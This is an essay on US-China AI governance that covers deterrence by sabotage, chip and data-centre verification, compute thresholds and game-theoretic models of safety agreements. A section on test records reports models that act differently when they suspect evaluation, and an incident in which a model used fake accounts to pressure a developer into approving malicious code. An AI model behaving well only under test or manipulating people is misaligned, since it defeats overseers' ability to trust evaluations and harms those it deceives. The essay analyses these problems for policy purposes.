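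Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, offers the best reply on behalf of self-interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. He argues that, over many years, the country that gains most from AI will be the one whose benefits exceed its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption by the widest margin, so good risk management helps a country win. The argument works well for frequent domestic failures, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, but less well for a disaster that may never happen or that would end the competition for everyone.

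It also has little force for leaders who believe that the first country to reach AGI will win outright. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that competing for first place could produce a race to the bottom on safety, though they do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If they are right about China, caution would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than its leaders suppose. But American officials would want good evidence about Chinese projects before relying on that judgment, and the parallel approach was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

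Self-interest, then, is probably enough to make a state adopt safeguards that barely weaken its position. It is a weak reason to adopt safeguards that take months, unless the state is well ahead or can see that its rival is also waiting. An example of a government that held back its best model for a long time as its lead shrank, without asking its rival for any assurance, could overturn this judgment, but the restrictions on Mythos are not such a case.

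Supporters of parallel action don't rule out further measures. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient, and MacCarthy and Schonander would allow the talks to cover red lines and limits on releases after a period of confidence-building. They disagree with supporters of red lines partly about timing.

### Keeping the lead first

McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if a non-state group used AI to build a biological weapon, and that dealing with this will eventually take cooperation. But before the May 2026 summit, he argued that Beijing cared more about catching up than about such risks, and would not accept limits on its AI as long as it thought it could close an eight-month gap. He also argued that any agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

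He would therefore change China's incentives before seeking an agreement. He argued that the United States should close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. Since Chinese firms would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year, he thought tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expected that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on America's. It would also comply, because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating. In the meantime, he would allow narrow talks on safety.

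Bessent made a shorter version of the argument in May, when he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

On this view, China will accept few meaningful limits while the gap is small, and any eventual agreement will constrain Chinese models more than American ones. McGuire would be wrong if Beijing, while only months behind, agreed to a burdensome limit that outsiders could check, or if the gap grew to two years and Beijing still refused such a limit.

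The second outcome is quite possible. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms control for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. Leaders who believe this might find an agreement least attractive when they are weakest. His plan would also have the United States use better AI to detect Chinese violations, while China would have no comparable way to confirm that the United States was keeping to its own limits. China might sign such a deal out of fear, but it would have a strong reason to abandon it as soon as it caught up.

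It is also uncertain whether the United States can widen the gap. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued that chip export controls have failed and that the two countries should seek a safety agreement now, according to The Wire China. In September, Xiao described Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to American models. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of Chinese views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects more broadly that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

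A lead also makes a country safer only if its companies spend the extra months on testing and repairs. This is in some tension with McGuire's plan to use the lead as leverage, which requires the United States to preserve it, because American companies would give up those months by spending them on safety work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence addresses the case that parallel action handles badly, in which a state wants to race because it expects a great prize for winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that its rivals would take the prize away. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes as follows:

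1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They would also suffer if the project escaped its makers' control, so they would see a threat to their survival either way.
3. They have the means to interfere. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, and most companies' security is lax.
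4. They would therefore threaten sabotage. They might begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or other targets.
5. Each state would expect this and would abandon any attempt to dominate the others through AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja argue that sabotage would clearly be justified against a huge fleet of AI systems that was designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. So deterrence, if it works, should lead states to limit fully automated AI research. It should also lead them to keep their large data centres visible and easy to disrupt, which conflicts with the wish to protect model weights from thieves. Deterrence would do little about an ordinary model that helps a terrorist,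 because such a model does not threaten to give any state dominance.

A minimal version of MAIM requires no treaty, but a government still has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to attack. It can't take the rival's word for it, so without inspectors it would have to rely on espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions include inspections and other forms of verification. They think governments will agree to these only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage would create that pressure.

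### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI research becomes automated gradually, so it would never be obvious that a rival had crossed the line, as it would be with a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on coding agents.

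Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a government that would notice a grid failure at once might not notice for months that a foreign company had removed the last people from its research team.

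It could also see a threat that wasn't there. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who learn that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Missing a real advance is just as easy. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less money and equipment than its American counterparts, and analysts who had only counted chips would have missed it.

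Inspections could reduce both kinds of mistake. But in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, David Abecassis argues that the plan for obtaining them is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet it can't tell which projects are dangerous without inspections. It could threaten other targets instead, but this would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

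Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project. Engineers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to one from before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is among the best-known successes of cyber sabotage, yet it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also reports that in war games about AI, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

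If sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because the state has to divert money into protecting its data centres, which reveals its intentions. This is a fair reply, but a threat that slows a race achieves much less than one that prevents it.

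The saboteur would also be taking a risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target had nuclear weapons, but the United States does, and Wildeford and Delaney note that its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence rather than attack.

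A formal model explains why nuclear deterrence is steadier. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considers a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. If the strike fails, the state suffers destruction D, and it pays a cost I in either case. Striking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. Waiting therefore becomes the better choice when the other side can reliably retaliate or when war would be more destructive. In the model's race to AGI, waiting protects nobody, because the state that comes second is dominated if the winner controls its AI and shares in the disaster if the winner does not.

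Hendrycks and Khoja object to such comparisons because MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance rather than by retaliation. They are right, but the whole scheme therefore depends on the sabotage working in time. Sabotage might also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

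Others at RAND want countries to be able to survive coming second in the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient, so that no rival expects to gain much by attacking. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or to bomb a data centre, and would find it easier to delay a model for safety reasons.

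The clearest evidence against deterrence would be a state openly handing its AI research over to machines while capable rivals did nothing. Abecassis asked in 2025 why governments, apart from using export controls, weren't already threatening sabotage, and the question has become harder to answer as AI has taken over more of the research. The MIRI essay proposes a much earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor whether a state crosses that line, but enforcing it would delay some of AI's benefits.

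## The case for rules on computing facilities, and what inspectors could check

A model's behaviour is hard to predict, so supporters of rules on computing facilities would base an agreement on the chips, the data centres that house them and the computations run there. They would ask as little as possible about the model's character.

Building AI takes algorithms, data and chips. A company can hide algorithms and data on a drive or send them abroad in minutes, but chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips the easiest of the three to control. Specialised AI chips also outperform ordinary ones by so much that a state could hardly cheat on a large scale without them.

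### What a clean test record proves

The obvious alternative is to test the model itself, many times. Suppose testers give it n separate tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

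After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If customers then gave it a million tasks, it could fail 1,000 times. To lower that possible failure rate to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean trials, and someone would have to judge every one correctly.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real work. Many models now show evaluation awareness, meaning they suspect they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, clean trials are no evidence of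 how it behaves the rest of the time, however many are run.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognizes a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in an earlier AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. If a developer and a friendly government can't settle this, Chinese officials reading the results from Beijing would have little hope of doing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

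Access to a company's private documents may not be enough to confirm its safety claims. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal version of its report. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its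 monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it cut nothing. Still, the reviewers were experts from the company's own country, reading its internal documents with its consent, and most of what they could confirm was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and a rival government would start with less access and more suspicion than these reviewers did.

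### Four things inspectors would have to establish

Rules on computing need evidence too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, work out what inspectors would have to establish about any project that uses thousands of advanced chips for months:

1. Declared models and outputs came about as the operator claims. If a company says that certain code and data produced a certain model, inspectors need to know that they did. Otherwise they may be examining a decoy.
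2. Evaluation results are true. Someone really ran the agreed test on that model, and the computer reported the real score.
3. The operator has accounted for all the work its known data centres do, so that no declared site has enough spare capacity for a secret project.
4. The state has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

Most inspection proposals address only part of this list. The fourth point is the hardest to settle because it is a negative claim about an entire country, and the host cannot prove it, however much it honestly discloses.

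The list depends little on what the agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues point out that, whatever the rule, most of the work is identifying which models, data and code an operator used, after which inspectors can run any test they like. Two governments could therefore start building the verification system before agreeing on the rules.

The second point guarantees only that a score is authentic, which doesn't help if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that inspectors may remain unable to confirm many important properties of AI systems even after engineers have solved the security and authenticity problems, because the science of evaluation is still young. With rules on facilities, a rival can learn which model is running and where, but someone still has to determine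 the model's properties.

Scher and Thiergart would rule out hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory, and would put less effort into searching for secret buildings. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. The chip supply chain, however, is narrow. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared facility and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would have to monitor production at both Nvidia and Huawei, which would make the US and Chinese governments uncomfortable. Chips smuggled before the count began would remain a source of doubt.

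### Six ways of looking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer would cover all four points by itself if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side may not trust |
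| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, while a separate trusted cluster re-runs some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and nobody has the trusted cluster yet |
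| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Works poorly if few people know, or if they are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the layers that rely on people probably fail together. A project with a small, devoted staff who had rehearsed their answers would defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and it would be harder to spy on. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret state project also risks prison in either country.

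The human layers are nearly ready because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers that depend on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For the next few years, confirmation would therefore depend mostly on people talking, supported by visits and satellite photographs.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Several of these schemes rely on the same trick, which is to repeat a small part of a computation and see whether the answer matches. In outline it works like this:

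1. As the data centre works, it produces a cryptographic commitment for each stretch of computing. This is a short string of characters calculated from the code, data and weights involved. It reveals nothing about them, but the operator can't change them later without the string failing to match.
2. The operator keeps a register of which job each chip was doing and when.
3. Some time afterwards, inspectors choose a few stretches at random.
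4. The operator feeds the real code and data for those stretches into a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks them against the strings, repeats the work and compares the results.

Suppose, for example, that a data centre has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator divides its register into 10,000 equal stretches, and inspectors re-run 100 of them without finding a mismatch. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the register is false. False entries could still hide other work taking up to roughly 2 million chip-hours.

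An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 990 trillion operations a second. If chips of that kind run at 40% of their rated speed, 2 million chip-hours allow about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for some regulation, would take 70 million chip-hours, nearly all the chip-hours in the month. The inspectors have therefore ruled out such a run by a wide margin. A cluster of 1,000 trusted chips could have done the inspectors' re-running within the month.

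The same statistical rule is therefore far more useful for checking computations than for checking behaviour. A dangerous model may need to misbehave only once, but a state that wants to train a large forbidden model has to falsify a large part of its computing records. The state also has to commit to those records before it knows which ones inspectors will check, whereas a model can often tell when it is being tested.

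In practice the re-running would be messier. Chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same work, so inspectors would have to allow some tolerance, and an operator might hide things within it. An operator could also declare honest jobs but exaggerate how long they took, or write code designed to look innocent when someone re-runs a fragment of it. Baker and colleagues list all these among the problems researchers still need to solve.

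Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure that requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the connections between groups. The data centre could still serve customers but would be very bad at training large models. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would have to be able to visit and watch the cables.

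### Chips that enforce the rules

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the checks into the hardware. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It could record what the chip had done in a form that outsiders could verify, and it could stop the chip from running work that broke the rules.

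Enforcement would stop violations before they happened, but governments have good reason to be nervous about it. Aarne and Petrie note that if one bloc designed the processors, it could use deliberate flaws to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. China would be very unlikely to install a device that might let Washington switch off its data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, and the Pentagon would be just as wary of a Chinese device.

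Rivals could try to establish trust in an existing processor design, but companies usually develop such designs in a hurry and for lower stakes. A hidden weakness can also be very hard to find afterwards. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Engineers from both sides could instead design a new processor together and justify each choice to one another. If that proved impossible, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. The blocs would still need a casing that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's.

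A good design is no protection against a factory that secretly makes bad copies. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every 1,000, and testing them exhaustively. If a saboteur slips in 1,000 bad devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that sampling finds a compromised device is 95% if there are 3,000 of them, but only 0.1% if there is one. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need many compromised devices and would probably be caught. A spy who wanted to copy a model out of the system might need just one, so sampling offers almost no protection against such theft.

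### Showing enough without showing too much

Inspections that reveal whether a state is cheating may also reveal how to defeat it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. Each state needs enough monitoring to be sure that its rival is complying, but will refuse monitoring that endangers its own security. If one side needs more monitoring than the other will accept, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer a world with fewer weapons.

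AI makes this trade-off unusually severe. An inspector who reads the code for a training run learns a good deal about how to train the model, whereas counting a rival's missiles doesn't teach anyone how to build one. Walking around a data centre also shows an inspector where to attack it, which matters if states are relying on the threat of sabotage.

The problem arises even between an American company and its chosen American evaluator. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a lot of non-public data about how far AI was speeding up its own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*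 (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader in Beijing cannot check much of this and has to rely on METR's word.

Harack and colleagues propose handling the trade-off with a neutral data centre that rivals would build, maintain and guard together. One side would bring its model and the other its secret tests. Only the results would come out, and neither side could read the other's data. They describe two ways of linking this building to the ordinary data centres where models run. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the data. The other uses verification devices in the network to produce commitments about all the traffic.

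Neither method is ready for use between rival great powers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty and cost of the network version need more research. The neutral data centre would also be a major target for spies, since it would handle the most valuable secrets of both countries. Training methods lose value as they age, so negotiators could reduce the damage from a leak by delaying the checks, but a six-month delay would mean that inspectors caught violations six months late.

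### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms might improve rapidly and that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss. They are unsure whether five years of work would make a system for detecting computing emergencies verifiable. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then. States can already verify some arrangements, such as pooling money and chips for a joint project.

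Estimates of how long it would take to get ready differ greatly from method to method. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The vast majority of methods, they thought, needed years of research first. Harack and colleagues estimate that teams might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. Entirely new features inside AI chips would take several years, because factories would have to produce the new chips in large numbers and data centres would have to replace the old ones.

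These are informed guesses by people who want verification to succeed, and nobody has tested such a system against a government determined to cheat. The timelines also start only when states begin serious work. McGuire's claim that any AI agreement would be impossible to verify is therefore close to true for an agreement with demanding rules on computation that the two countries signed tomorrow, but it is a poor forecast for one they spent several years preparing. A government that is unsure whether it will ever want such an agreement can still fund the research now at little risk.

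More intrusive access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors who live at a data centre and watch every cable need fewer sophisticated devices than inspectors who are allowed to visit only twice a year. If the United States and China became frightened enough, they could probably confirm quite a lot within months, but they would have to give up more secrecy than either would today.

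### A draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from MIRI, shows what rules on computing might look like at their strictest. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which goes far beyond confirming a few safety properties, but its inspection provisions would also suit narrower agreements.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency before starting them, while runs below 10²² would need no permission. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where the agency would monitor how operators used the chips. If the agency couldn't tell what some chips were being used for, the operator would have to turn them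 off.

The agency could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. A majority of its 15-member council would have to approve each visit. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no veto, so either might have to admit inspectors against its will. The inspected state would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The draft would also oblige states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and would allow military action against a dangerous project as a last resort.

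MIRI's drafters call their numbers guesses, and the numbers may not fit together well. A group of 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full rated speed, which real training never quite reaches, so small clusters seem a modest worry. But the same group would reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks. Someone with a stolen model and half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore break that limit without owning anything the agency monitors. This matters if a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards or give it a dangerous skill.

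### The trouble with compute thresholds

Laws and treaty proposals often use training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, as a rough measure of how dangerous the model might be. A disclosure by Anthropic casts doubt on that measure. On 4 December, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish now says that a threshold at that level misses capable models, and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

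If the threshold in an agreement between rivals misses frontier models, a state could follow the rule exactly, pass every inspection and still build what the rule was meant to prevent. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the following day, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since dangerous projects might fit into unmonitored clusters.

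Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. In Nesov's example, if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Another commenter drew the more worrying conclusion that secret projects are easier than some planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

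Both points seem right, and together they suggest a lower threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, a month-long training run would need about 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁶, about 10,000 to reach 10²⁵ and about 1,000 to reach MIRI's 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues' methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would suit a threshold of 10²⁵ reasonably well, but some violations of a 10²⁴ threshold would be too small for them. In the earlier example, 100 clean re-runs left room for 3 × 10²⁴ secret operations. That is below Anthropic's threshold but three times MIRI's, so inspectors would need about 300 clean re-runs to rule out a run of 10²⁴.

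No fixed limit on training compute will last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a cap on training compute to slow AI progress without pausing it, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Harack and colleagues think building a verification system would take about that long.

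MIRI's draft would let the agency's director lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but keeping them lower for more than 30 days would require the council's agreement. It would also restrict research into more efficient training. To enforce those restrictions, the agency might interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The case for regulating hardware started from the difficulty of policing ideas, but a strict cap would eventually require states to police ideas too.

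States would also have to decide when to loosen a cap. Finke looked at eight groups of earlier agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. He also recommends that any state that wants to leave give four months' notice. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A shorter period could give the remaining states too little time to respond.

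Limits on total computing might work better than limits on each training run. Companies use many of their chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent speed. The paper models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where the labour can be human or artificial. If AI quadruples a company's research labour but its compute stays the same, progress only about doubles. It quadruples if compute grows equally fast. A rule on the total would therefore restrain a company even when each of its models takes little compute to train. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and reading power meters, but the rule would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

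Some researchers at the leading companies would rather measure the model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss might differ greatly in what they can do. A rival would also need proof that the reported loss was accurate and belonged to the right model, which would require the same inspections as rules on computing facilities.

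McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and the speed of AI-driven research as well as its training compute. For rival states, the most defensible use of a compute threshold is probably to decide which projects to examine more closely. A project above 10²⁵ operations would have to declare its models and let inspectors run the agreed tests on them. Inspectors would leave a project below it alone unless other evidence aroused suspicion. If the threshold were badly chosen, inspectors would then waste some inspections or miss some models, but the two governments could correct the number without renegotiating everything else.

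## Telling shared interests apart from limits on military advantage

Every inspection reveals some of a state's secrets, so governments need to know which safety properties are worth inspecting for. The condition that each state should gain when its rival's AI has the property is too broad. China and the United States would each gain if the other stopped using AI in its armed forces, so "no military AI" meets the condition, even though neither country is likely to agree to it.

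A safety property can protect a country from its own AI, from its rival's AI, or from both. An off switch does both, since an American model that nobody could stop would endanger Americans first. Giving up military AI does very little for Americans unless China gives it up too. A property that protects a country only from its rival's AI is a limit on military advantage. Such limits can be well worth negotiating, but they are ordinary arms control, and each side will be tempted to cheat.

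### A model with two states

A simple model illustrates how much this matters, though it treats the two states as identical, which the United States and China are not. Each state decides whether to give its AI some property. It gains b if its own AI has the property and d if its rival's AI does. It loses c₁ if it adopts the property alone and c₂ if both states adopt it. The loss c₁ is at least as large as c₂, because a state that adopts the property alone may also lose ground to its rival.

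| | Rival adopts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| State adopts | b + d − c₂ | b − c₁ |
| State does not | d | 0 |

What the states need from each other depends on these numbers:

- If b is greater than c₁, each state adopts the property whatever its rival does. Nobody has to confirm anything.
- If b lies between c₂ and c₁, each state adopts only if it is sure enough of the other. Confirmation is then all an agreement needs.
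- If b is below c₂ but b + d is above it, both states are better off when both adopt, yet each would do better still by letting the other adopt alone. An agreement needs penalties as well as confirmation.
- If d is zero or negative, there is no shared interest, because neither state gains from its rival's having the property.

Limits on military advantage usually have a b close to zero, so they need penalties if they are worth having at all.

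Suppose that b is 3, d is 4, c₁ is 5 and c₂ is 2. If both states adopt the property, each gets 5. If only one does, it gets −2 and the free rider gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. A state that knows its rival has adopted gets 5 by doing the same and 4 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it. But a state that expects its rival not to adopt won't adopt either, so both can stay at 0 although both would prefer 5.

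How sure does a state have to be? Adopting is the better bet when the chance that the rival has adopted is greater than

(c₁ − b) ÷ (c₁ − c₂) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2) ≈ 67%

Officials who start at 50% could reach that level of confidence with a fairly weak inspection. If compliant developers pass it 95% of the time, cheats need only pass less than about 47% of the time. In a tighter race, officials would need better evidence. If falling behind were so harmful that c₁ was 11, they would need to be 89% sure, and the inspection would have to catch cheats about 88% of the time.

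The gain d does not appear in the formula, so a state that becomes more afraid of its rival's AI needs the same amount of evidence as before to adopt the safeguard itself, even though it has more to gain from an agreement.

If b falls from 3 to 1, each state gets 3 when both adopt, but a free rider still gets 4. Each state then wants to cheat precisely when it is sure the other is honest, so better inspections alone won't sustain the agreement. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be greater than 2 to deter cheating.

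### The trust dilemma

Game theorists call a situation like the one with b at 3 a trust dilemma. Both players would rather cooperate, but if one defects, the other does better by defecting too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from the assumptions of those who support racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a race could provoke a war, end in an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people in the winning country enough power to end its democracy, so each state should prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

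They admit that a state might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. By the same reasoning, inspections that cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would persuade the United States to wait.

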